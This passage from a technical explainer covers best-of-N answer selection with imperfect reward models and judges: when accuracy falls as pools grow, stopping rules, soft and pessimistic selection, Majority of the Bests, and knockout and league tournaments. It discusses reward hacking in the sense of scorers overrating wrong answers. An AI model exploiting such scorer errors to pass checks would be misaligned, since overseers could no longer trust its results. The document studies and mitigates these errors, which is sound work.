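In a pool of two, the result depends on whether the pairwise accuracy q is above one half. In a very large pool, each group's top score comes from the extreme upper tail of its distribution, so the group whose tail reaches higher wins almost every time, even if its average is lower. These two conditions give four patterns.

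| Pairwise accuracy | Group with the higher extreme scores | Usual pattern as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above one half | Correct | Steady gain |
| Below one half | Correct | Delayed gain, after an initial fall |
| Above one half | Wrong | Gain, then decline |
| Below one half | Wrong | Steady decline |

For large pools, the analysis uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. For most common distributions, the distribution of the maximum, once shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three shapes, depending on whether the upper tail falls off quickly, falls off slowly or stops at a fixed limit. Yano and colleagues compare how fast the highest score among correct answers and the highest score among wrong answers rise as the pool grows. If neither outgrows the other, accuracy approaches a value between 0 and 100%. With normally distributed scores, this happens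 only when correct and wrong answers have identical score distributions, so selection is no better than a random pick.

### A worked case with normal scores

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). In a small pool the means matter most, but as the pool grows, the group with the larger standard deviation gains ground. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and later falls. Setting the two maxima equal, and using N for the size of both groups, gives the crossover scale

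N* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²))

where the spread gap is the difference between the standard deviations. For a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, N* is exp(1 / 0.32), or about 23.

N* is roughly the pool size at which the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one. Accuracy usually starts to fall before that, so the best pool size is usually smaller than N*. Suppose half the samples are correct, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4. Integrating over the two distributions gives these accuracies.

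| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 67.2% | 65.9% | 63.2% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 49.4% |

Results peak at seven or eight candidates, about a third of N*. The peak is flat, so any pool size from 4 to 16 comes within about 1.3 points of the best result. With 256 candidates, selection does slightly worse than a single sample.

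Either doubling the mean gap or halving the spread gap raises the crossover scale N* from 23 to about 270,000.

Gao and colleagues' finding that normal noise can't cause a decline doesn't cover this case, because they assumed that the noise is the same for good and bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors are largest for poor answers, selection can end up worse than a random pick. They also show that if errors don't depend on quality and quality has an upper limit, normal errors allow the selected answer's quality to keep improving towards that limit. Under the same conditions, errors with exponential tails, which produce large values more often, make quality level off. If extreme errors are more common still, as in Student's t-distribution, quality eventually returns to that of a random pick.

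### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues checked the theory on their 10,000-answer pools. They used six reward models on three combinations of benchmark and generating model, and the scores of wrong answers varied more than those of correct answers in 16 of the 18 cases.

On individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean score in 71% of cases, but wrong answers had the larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy in these cases eventually declines as the pool grows. About 18% of cases fell under steady gain, 10% under steady decline and 1% under delayed gain.

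Yet accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at 8,192 candidates for all four reward models with published averages. Some declines probably begin only in very large pools. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward model RAMO gave mean scores of −2.8 for correct answers and −4.0 for wrong ones, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4, which puts N* near 22. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on the same generator's MATH answers, N* is above 20,000. Both values are rough because the mean scores cover many problems and the real scores are skewed.

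### Why an imperfect scorer improves slowly

An oracle's failure rate, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially with N. When p = 0.3, two more samples roughly halve it. An imperfect scorer can fail even when the pool contains many correct answers, because each additional wrong answer might outscore them.

Suppose scores are normal and correct answers have the larger standard deviation, by a factor r. The top correct score is then high enough that only about one in N correct answers exceeds it. For a normal distribution, the share of wrong answers above that level is roughly (1/N)^(r²). The pool has on the order of N wrong answers, so the chance that at least one wins falls roughly as

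N × N^(−r²) = N^(−(r² − 1))

This is a power of N, also called a polynomial rate. With r = 1.2, the exponent is −0.44, and halving the failure rate takes almost five times as many samples. The estimate leaves out factors that change more slowly than a power of N. If the standard deviations are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly than any power of N.

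Yano and colleagues derive this exponent in an appendix. Their main text uses a simpler approximation that gives 2(r − 1), or 0.40 in this example.

### Stopping without labels

A pipeline has no labels showing which candidates are correct, so it can't calculate N* directly. Yano and colleagues estimate it from the scores alone. After drawing 32 candidates, the pipeline fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the pipeline calculates N* and stops once it has drawn at least that many candidates. Otherwise it continues, repeating the test as scores come in, until it reaches the planned pool size. When it stops, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

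They tested the rule by drawing simulated pools from the 10,000 saved answers. The table shows accuracy with a planned pool of 8,192 answers, on all problems and on those they classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems: full pool | All problems: stopping rule | Hacking problems: full pool | Hacking problems: stopping rule | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
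| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saved between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it prevented only part of the decline. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the hacking problems was 15.8% at 32 candidates, twice what the rule achieved with a planned pool of 8,192. A fixed limit of 32 candidates would have preserved accuracy on those problems but lowered overall accuracy from 37.3% to 32.6%.

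Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci and colleagues. The results were similar up to about 64 candidates per problem, but at 1,024 their rule reached 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best of the five versions.

The rule assumes that scores form two roughly normal groups and that correct answers are in the higher one. Wrong answers had the higher mean score in 11% of cases. In most of these, their scores also had the larger spread, so the rule would not trigger and accuracy would keep falling. The rule could stop too early in the 1.4% of cases where accuracy recovers in large pools. Requiring a mean gap of at least 1.0 cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of cases where stopping can help from 71% to 57%. That threshold depends on the reward model's scale, so a developer can't reuse it with another scorer.

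Two further problems follow from how the rule works. It fits two groups even when every answer is wrong, and the groups may then reflect something other than correctness, such as length. With only a few dozen scores, small errors in the estimated spreads can change N* enormously. The saving is therefore better established than the protection against overoptimisation.

### Choosing N on labelled prompts

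A developer with labelled prompts can measure the effect of pool size directly. The prompts should resemble those the system will receive, and the generating model, scorer and settings should match the planned system. The developer first draws more candidates per prompt than the largest pool being considered, for example 128 if the limit is 32. The scorer then rates each candidate, and a program or person marks it right or wrong. For essays, a human quality rating can replace the mark.

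These candidates give the accuracy at every smaller pool size without new samples. Gao and colleagues used this method, which they took from *WebGPT*. For each prompt, the developer sorts the n candidates from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank n). The candidate at rank r wins a random pool of N if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which happens with probability

C(r − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N)

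Adding these probabilities for the correct candidates gives the expected accuracy on that prompt. Suppose four candidates, ordered from lowest score to highest, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. Expected accuracy is 50% for N = 1 and N = 2, 25% for N = 3 and 0% for N = 4. If the pipeline breaks ties at random, candidates with equal scores share their combined probability equally.

The developer then averages the results over half the prompts and compares pool sizes such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Gui and colleagues show that if the chance of being correct rises with the score percentile and then falls, accuracy also has a single peak as N grows. In that case, the developer can stop at the first increase in N that brings no gain. Real curves are noisy, so a sensible choice is the smallest N whose accuracy is indistinguishable from the best. The developer should then check the gain over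 a single sample on the other half of the prompts, because the size that looks best on one set may do so partly by luck.

The developer should also plot the curve for each type of task, since results may improve up to 32 candidates in mathematics but peak at four in programming. For pools of 32, Gui and colleagues compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring candidates with that of the whole pool. They limit N for any task where the top four are less accurate on average. This check and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help.

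The curve can't be reliably extrapolated to pools larger than those measured. Gui and colleagues prove that a scoring flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points at N = 16, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000. A developer needs to draw and label larger pools before raising N beyond the measured range.

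## Changing the selection rule to guard against scorer errors

A small pool limits the damage from overrated answers but also contains fewer correct ones. Other selection rules keep the large pool and rely less on the single highest score. The simplest makes the choice partly random.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws one candidate from the pool, and candidate i, with score sᵢ, has the probability

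P(i) = exp(β × sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × sⱼ)

This is the softmax function that language models use to choose tokens, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0, every candidate has the same chance, so the result is no better than a single sample. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Take the egg problem again, where B and C are correct, and suppose the scorer overrates A for its neat layout.

| Candidate | Score | Chance at β = 2 | Chance at β = 20 |
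|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 35% | 83% |
| B (correct) | 0.81 | 30% | 14% |
| C (correct) | 0.74 | 26% | 3% |
| D (wrong) | 0.22 | 9% | 0% |

Best-of-N returns A, which is wrong. Soft selection returns a correct answer 55% of the time at β = 2 and 17% at β = 20. If the scorer gives A its original 0.40, best-of-N always succeeds, while soft selection succeeds 71% of the time at β = 2 and more than 99.9% at β = 20. Across a mix of these two cases, soft selection at β = 2 beats best-of-N only if the scorer overrates A more than about a third of the time.

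The rule needs no extra calls to the model or the scorer. But doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a β value tuned for one scorer may not suit another.

Softening also limits how far a large pool can push the choice towards rare answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 2, no answer can become more than e², or 7.4, times as likely as in a single sample. Best-of-1,000 can make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, express this limit as a bound on KL divergence, where R is the highest possible score:

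KL ≤ log(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−βR)))

For β = 2, R = 1 and N = 1,000, the bound is 1.99 nats, compared with 5.91 for best-of-1,000.

They also bound the regret, which is the average true quality of the best possible answers minus that of the returned ones:

regret ≤ √ε × (√C₁ + √C₂) + R × √(2 log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + log(C₂)/β

C₁ is 1 divided by the chance that a sample gets the highest possible score, and C₂ is 1 divided by the chance that a sample has the highest true quality. ε is the scorer's average squared error when β is near zero, and it rises towards its largest squared error as β grows. A higher β therefore shrinks the last term but increases the first, so an intermediate β may give the smallest bound.

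The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to be useful for choosing β for most text. If one sample in 10,000 has the highest true quality, √C₂ is 100. A typical scoring error of 0.01 then makes the first term at least 1, which is the whole range of a 0-to-1 scale. A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee smaller regret.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection with a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using a language-model judge to measure true quality. With a weak reward model, the quality of the selected answers fell when the pool was large, and soft selection reduced this drop.

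### Choosing β

According to Aminian and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for hedging against overrated candidates in both best-of-N and its soft version. A developer with labelled prompts can also choose β directly. For each prompt, the expected accuracy is the sum of P(i) over the correct candidates, so the developer can compare any number of β values using saved scores, without drawing new samples.

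The best value of β can change with the type of scoring error. The robot-control paper *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tested four values with 75 candidate actions per decision and three kinds of error in the simulator that scored them. The paper divided the scores by their typical spread, which makes β comparable across the three kinds of error. The table compares best-of-N with the β values the paper highlights.

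| Simulator error | β | Safe completions: best-of-N | Safe completions: soft | Episodes with violations: best-of-N | Episodes with violations: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Taking a single action gave 43.8% safe completions and violations in 10.3% of episodes. No β was best on both measures for every kind of error. The gains are also uncertain. Each figure covers 600 episodes, so a four-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent, and the highlighted values come from the same results.

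A stricter rule based on the same predictions did not solve the problem. In the paper's test, this rule discarded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the remaining one with the best predicted progress. With noisy object positions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more unsafe actions that looked safe and scored well.

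### Drawing from the top of the pool

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a rule that uses only the ranking of the candidates. It scores N candidates, keeps the top N/M (rounded up) and returns one of these at random. With N = 128 and M = 16, it picks among the top eight.

No answer can become more than about M times as likely as in a single sample, so a developer can enlarge the pool without making the choice more extreme. When M is 16, a larger pool only locates the top sixteenth of the score distribution more precisely. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't affect the choice, so this rule avoids one difficulty of soft best-of-N, but the developer still has to choose M.

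The rule chooses somewhat worse answers when the scorer is good. If the scorer ranks answers perfectly, an answer chosen from the top eight of 128 beats a fresh sample about 97% of the time, compared with 99% for best-of-128 and 94% for best-of-16. Sriraman and Block prove that the rule prevents the decline in large pools, but they report no experiments. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers don't need that protection.

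### Coverage and InferenceTimePessimism

Pessimistic rules assume that a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually sees, and hold back from choosing them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, base such a rule on coverage, which describes how often the model already writes the kind of answer that the developer wants. For a target distribution of good answers, the coverage coefficient is

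C = average over the target's answers of (target probability / model probability)

A small coefficient C means good coverage. Suppose the target contains only correct answers, in the same proportions in which the model writes them. If the model is correct 30% of the time, each correct answer is 1/0.3 times as likely under the target as under the model, so C is about 3.3. If the model is correct 1% of the time, C is 100.

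Coverage matters because it limits how badly a scorer can mislead. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is ε, its average error on answers from a distribution with coefficient C is at most ε√C. An error of 0.1 can therefore grow to at most 0.2 when C is 4, but to 1 when C is 100. InferenceTimePessimism, the rule that Huang and colleagues propose, looks for the output distribution that maximises

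average score − τ × (C − 1)/2

where C is now the coefficient of the output distribution itself. The penalty grows as the output concentrates on answers that the model rarely writes. Huang and colleagues call the setting τ "β", but it works in the opposite direction to the β of soft best-of-N, since a larger value makes the rule more cautious.

The pipeline approximates this distribution in two stages. It first draws and scores N candidates and finds the threshold λ at which the weights

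w = max(0, (score − λ) / τ)

average 1 over the pool. It then draws fresh candidates one at a time and accepts each with probability w/M, where M = (R − λ)/τ and R is the highest possible score. It returns the first one it accepts. If it rejects N in a row, it returns one more sample without checking it.

For the egg pool with A overrated at 0.90, τ = 0.2 gives λ = 0.55. The weights are 1.75 for A, 1.30 for B, 0.95 for C and 0 for D. If the model wrote only these four answers and wrote them equally often, the pipeline would return A 44% of the time and a correct answer 56% of the time. At τ = 0.02, all the weight falls on A, as in best-of-N.

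Output quality has a guaranteed minimum that does not fall as N grows, because the pessimistic rule makes no answer more than about M times as likely as it is in a single sample. In this example, with scores from 0 to 1, M is 2.25. Suppose the model writes a badly wrong answer with a perfect score once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-10,000 would return it 63% of the time, which is the chance that it appears at least once. The pessimistic rule would return it about 0.02% of the time. Extra samples only make λ more accurate and the second stage less likely to end without accepting an answer. Quality can still fall as N grows if it was high by chance at a smaller N.

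The method can use about twice as many samples as best-of-N because the second stage draws new ones. It also needs a suitable τ and scores with a known maximum. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their rule's accuracy stayed nearly steady after its initial rise. However, this protection may not raise the best achievable accuracy. In a later paper, Huang's co-author Block and others observe that the rule does not easily beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of generating model and reward model.

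### Penalising unusual answers

That later paper, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applies pessimism to each candidate separately. Its method, called caution, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted score = reward − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the threshold in the previous method. T(x, y) is the list of internal activations at one layer of the reward model for prompt x and answer y. P is a smaller network trained to predict these activations on ordinary answers from the generating model. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the reward may be unreliable.

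Training P requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. At selection time, computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the reward score. The developer needs access to the reward model's activations, so the method won't work with most judges that run behind a commercial interface.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained P only on GSM8K. Each cell lists the highest accuracy at any pool size, then the accuracy at N = 512.

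| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, the pipeline did best when it ignored the reward and returned the most familiar-looking answer. The reward model therefore did more harm than good on those benchmarks, and a developer would do better to replace it than to correct it.

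Part of the gain may come from recognising the required answer format. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to a GSM8K problem laid out its steps at length, reached the wrong result and ignored the format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A simple program that rejects badly formatted answers might give some of the same benefit, so it is worth trying first.

The method was not very sensitive to the penalty's weight. In a separate GSM8K test, Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and mixed them in different proportions. Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, and 76.0%, 80.2% and 81.0% with penalty weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. What P predicted mattered more. When P learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of P predicted the activations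 more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

The main risk is that an unusual answer may be right. On a hard problem where the model's typical approach fails, the penalty counts against the rare candidate that uses a different approach.

### Majority of the Bests and score-weighted voting

When a program can tell whether two final answers match, score-weighted voting can add up the scores of all candidates that reach each answer and return the answer with the highest total. *Hidden States as Early Signals* weights votes this way.

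*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines votes and scores differently. The method draws m candidates from the pool at random, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the answer that won most often. This is meant to help because best-of-N may pick the correct answer only 50% of the time, yet still pick it more often than any other answer.

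The resampling uses saved scores, so it adds almost no computation, and a formula can replace it. If no two candidates have the same score, the candidate at rank r, counting from the lowest score, wins a resample with probability

(r/N)^m − ((r − 1)/N)^m

Suppose the egg problem now has nine candidates, with invented scores, and m = 3.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Resamples won |
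|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (correct) | 0.81, 0.74, 0.70 | 3 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 24 | 0.90, 0.22 | 2 | 1.12 | 30% |
| 29 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 | 4 | 2.35 | 17% |

Best-of-N returns 24, which has the highest single score. Majority vote and score-weighted voting both return 29. Majority of the Bests returns 19, because three of the four highest-scoring candidates reached it.

Score-weighted voting also depends on the zero point of the score scale. Subtracting 0.5 from every score leaves the ranking of the samples unchanged, but the totals become 0.75 for 19, 0.12 for 24 and 0.35 for 29, so 19 now wins. Preference reward models have no fixed zero point, so their totals are partly arbitrary. If the scores are negative, each extra vote lowers an answer's total. Majority of the Bests avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

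The resample size, m, has to be smaller than N. If m = N, the top-scoring candidate appears in at least 63% of resamples and wins all of those, so the method reproduces best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues choose m automatically by trying successively smaller values and picking the one where the shares of wins change least. Setting m to about √N worked almost as well.

The comparison used 128 candidates per problem on five benchmarks, with three generating models and two reward models. Majority of the Bests beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with GRM, a three-billion-parameter reward model.

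| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Score-weighted voting performed well on most benchmarks but failed badly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. An unsuitable zero point for the scores could cause such a failure. On MATH-500, where Rakhsha and colleagues give results for all six combinations of models, Majority of the Bests was 0 to 2.5 points more accurate than score-weighted voting and 2.5 to 11.4 points more accurate than best-of-N.

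Majority of the Bests does worst when a good scorer has to find a rare correct answer. If only one of 128 candidates is correct and it has the highest score, best-of-N returns it. But that candidate appears in only 8% of resamples of size m = 11, so a wrong answer will usually win more of them. When a wrong answer is the most frequent winner, the method will almost certainly return it, even if best-of-N would have had some chance of being right. Rakhsha and colleagues found the largest gains on problems where both the generating model and the scorer were fairly good but not reliable.

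### Is best-of-N optimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible rule, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is essentially optimal. Both analyses allow for an imperfect scorer, but they measure success differently.

Huang and colleagues compare the average true quality of the returned answers with that of a target distribution, and use ε for the scorer's root-mean-square error. In the worst case, even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can fall short of the target by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. InferenceTimePessimism limits the shortfall to a multiple of ε√C, and no method can guarantee a better rate. If the scorer's error falls to a tenth, this limit also falls to a tenth, while the worst-case shortfall for best-of-N falls only to about 22% of its earlier value.

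Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a fresh sample from the same model, with ties counting as half. They quantify the scorer's error as the average share of pairs it ranks differently from true quality. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. Measured by win rate, InferenceTimePessimism can do worse than their own top-of-the-pool rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

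The two measures can favour different rules because the win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose one rule always beats a single sample by 0.01 points, while another beats it by 0.50 points nine times in ten and loses by 0.50 points one time in ten. The first rule has the higher win rate, 100% against 90%, but the second has the higher average gain, 0.40 points against 0.01. The proof against best-of-N relies on rare answers that greatly affect average quality but barely change the win rate.

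The results therefore don't conflict, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Block co-wrote both papers, which find that best-of-N deteriorates when N is too large. They also find that it is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, because average quality and win rate then amount to the same measure. The papers differ on answers whose quality is a matter of degree, such as essays and advice. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits these better, since people usually judge them by comparing pairs and nobody observes a true numerical quality. But a win rate can hide a rare, very bad answer, which matters where such an answer would do serious harm.

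Both optimality results for best-of-N also assume that N is chosen well for each prompt, but most pipelines use the same N for every prompt. A rule that guards against scorer errors in large pools can therefore be useful even where best-of-N is optimal in theory.

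## Running a knockout or a league

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two forms of tournament, a knockout and a league, each become as reliable as the developer wants if given enough computation. Both algorithms can use a single language model to write the answers and judge them. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

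### The two algorithms

The knockout has four steps:

1. The model writes N candidates, each with its reasoning, so that the judge has more to compare than two final answers.
2. The pipeline pairs the candidates at random.
3. The judge compares each pair K times. The candidate that wins more of these comparisons advances, and a coin toss settles a tie.
4. The pipeline repeats steps 2 and 3 with the winners until one candidate remains, and returns it.

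Each match removes one candidate, so a knockout with N candidates and K judgments per match takes N + K(N − 1) calls: N to write the candidates and K(N − 1) to judge them. With 16 candidates and three judgments per match, that is 16 + 45 = 61 calls. The matches in a round can run at the same time, but a round can't start until the previous one has finished. With enough machines, the user waits for one answer and then log₂ N rounds of judging, or four rounds for 16 candidates.

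The league eliminates nobody:

1. The model writes N candidates.
2. For each candidate, the pipeline draws K opponents at random from the rest of the pool. The same opponent may come up more than once.
3. The judge compares the candidate once with each opponent. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.
4. The pipeline returns the candidate with the highest average.

A candidate with three wins, one tie and one loss has an average win rate of 3.5/5, or 0.70. The league takes N + NK calls, which is 96 for 16 candidates (N) with five opponents each (K). No comparison depends on the result of another, so they can all run at once. The user then waits only as long as it takes to generate one answer and make one judgment, however large the pool is.

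### Accuracy round by round

The accuracy of a knockout follows from the two-candidate formula given earlier, applied once per round. Suppose a share p of the candidates in a round is correct, and the judge picks the correct candidate with probability q whenever it meets a wrong one. The share among the winners is then

next p = p + (2q − 1) × p(1 − p)

The two candidates in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so they are independent and the formula applies again in the next round. The table starts from p = 0.3 and q = 0.7. With three independent judgments per match, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

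| Stage | Candidates left | Share correct, one judgment (q = 0.7) | Share correct, three judgments (q = 0.784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After round 1 | 8 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| After round 2 | 4 | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| After round 3 | 2 | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| After the final | 1 | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The three-judgment knockout makes 61 calls. A knockout among 32 candidates with one judgment per match makes 63 but gives only 76%, so repeating the judgments is the better use of calls in this example.

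As with judging in both orders, if a coin toss settles ties, two judgments are no more accurate than one, and four are no more accurate than three. An even K can still balance the order of the candidates in the prompt, which is how Chen and colleagues use it.

A knockout can also lower accuracy. If q is 0.4, the share of correct candidates falls in every round, from 30% to 16% after four rounds, so a single sample would be about twice as likely to be correct as the knockout's winner.

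### When repeated judgments help

A majority vote over three judgments raises q from 0.7 to 0.784 only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always gets the same 30% of pairs wrong, repeating its judgments doesn't raise q.

Buvanesh and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. If a judging procedure puts the wrong candidate ahead with probability e on a particular pair, they write

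e = e² + e(1 − e)

The e² term is the squared bias and e(1 − e) is the variance. For e = 0.3, these are 0.09 and 0.21. Taking the majority of three judgments lowers both terms on such a pair, because the majority is wrong only 22% of the time. On a pair with e = 0.7, the majority is wrong 78% of the time, so majority voting makes the result more consistent but less accurate.

In their tests, variance generally fell as they spent more on judging, while bias fell at first, then levelled off. From this trend, they estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error as spending grew. They tested other scoring and pairing schemes, not this knockout, but a knockout that repeats the same prompt faces the same limit.

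### What the knockout guarantees

Chen and colleagues make two assumptions about the problem at hand. The model must write a correct answer with some probability p above zero, and the judge must pick the correct candidate with probability at least q > 0.5 in *every* possible pair of a correct and a wrong answer. The chance of returning a wrong answer is then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

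The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that the pool contains no correct candidate. The rest comes from following one correct candidate through the tournament. If it loses to another correct candidate, a correct candidate still advances, so the tournament fails only if the judge gets one of at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches wrong. The exponential is an upper bound on the chance that a majority of K judgments is wrong in one match.

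The probability of failure therefore falls exponentially if N and K both grow, but the bound is far too loose for choosing K. With p = 0.3, q = 0.7 and 16 candidates, it requires 56 judgments per match to guarantee 95% accuracy, while the round-by-round formula gives 95% with nine.

Enlarging the pool is enough to lower the failure rate even if K stays fixed, but the rate falls more slowly. Once most candidates are correct, each doubling of the pool multiplies the failure rate by about 2(1 − q). For q = 0.7 this factor is 0.6, so the failure rate falls with pool size N roughly as the power law N^(−0.74).

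q must be above one half in every case, not just on average, because the wrong answers that survive to the later rounds are the ones the judge finds most convincing.

### What the league guarantees

The league can tolerate a judge that regularly gets particular pairs wrong. Its assumption concerns a candidate's average win rate μ against the model's own answers, weighted by how often the model writes each one. Chen and colleagues call a correct answer strong if its μ is higher than that of every wrong answer by at least some margin Δ > 0. The model has to write strong correct answers with a probability s above zero (the paper writes p_cs). Other correct answers may be weak, with any win rate. The bound is

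P(failure) ≤ (1 − s)^N + 2N × exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N × exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The three terms account for a pool with no strong correct answer, too few comparisons to measure the win rates, and a pool that doesn't represent the model's usual answers. This bound is even looser than the knockout's. For Δ = 0.2, the paper's conditions for a failure rate of 5% require about 2,500 candidates, each with about 2,500 comparisons.

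Two small examples in the paper show that neither assumption implies the other. In both, the model writes only three different answers. A is correct and makes up 20% of samples, while B and C are wrong and make up 20% and 60%.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A beats C | 60% | 90% |
| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| Average win rate of A | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average win rate of B | 0.72 | 0.52 |
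| Average win rate of C | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In example 1, A beats each wrong answer more often than not, so the knockout's guarantee holds. But B wins so many comparisons against the common answer C that it has the best average, and a large league returns B. In example 2, A loses to B more often than it wins, so the knockout's assumption fails. But A's wins against C give it the best average, and a large league returns A.

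These outcomes are for very large pools, and applying the round-by-round calculation to all three answers gives different results for small ones. With 16 candidates, the knockout in example 1 returns A only 35% of the time and B 53% of the time, because B also benefits from beating C in the early rounds. In example 2, the knockout returns A 58% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% with 64. Its accuracy falls towards zero only in larger pools, where C is mostly gone by the later rounds and A has to keep beating B.

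*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a knockout eliminated the correct answer. Six models answered a problem from the November 2025 HMMT competition, and one of them gave the correct answer, 254. It lost to 128 in the second round, when the judge gave it a score of 0.4 in the comparison. Majority vote and best-of-N also chose wrong answers. The paper's own method, which combines comparisons across the whole pool with separate scores, chose 254. Yao and colleagues picked the case to illustrate their method, so it isn't evidence of how often knockouts eliminate correct answers.

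### Results on graduate-level questions

Chen and colleagues tested both algorithms mainly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They used Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, and a mixed setting in which each model wrote half the candidates and made half the judgments. In the mixed setting, the knockout with K = 4 raised accuracy from 45% for a single sample to 55% with 64 candidates. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, rose from 60% to 72% on the GPQA-diamond subset with 16 candidates and K = 2.

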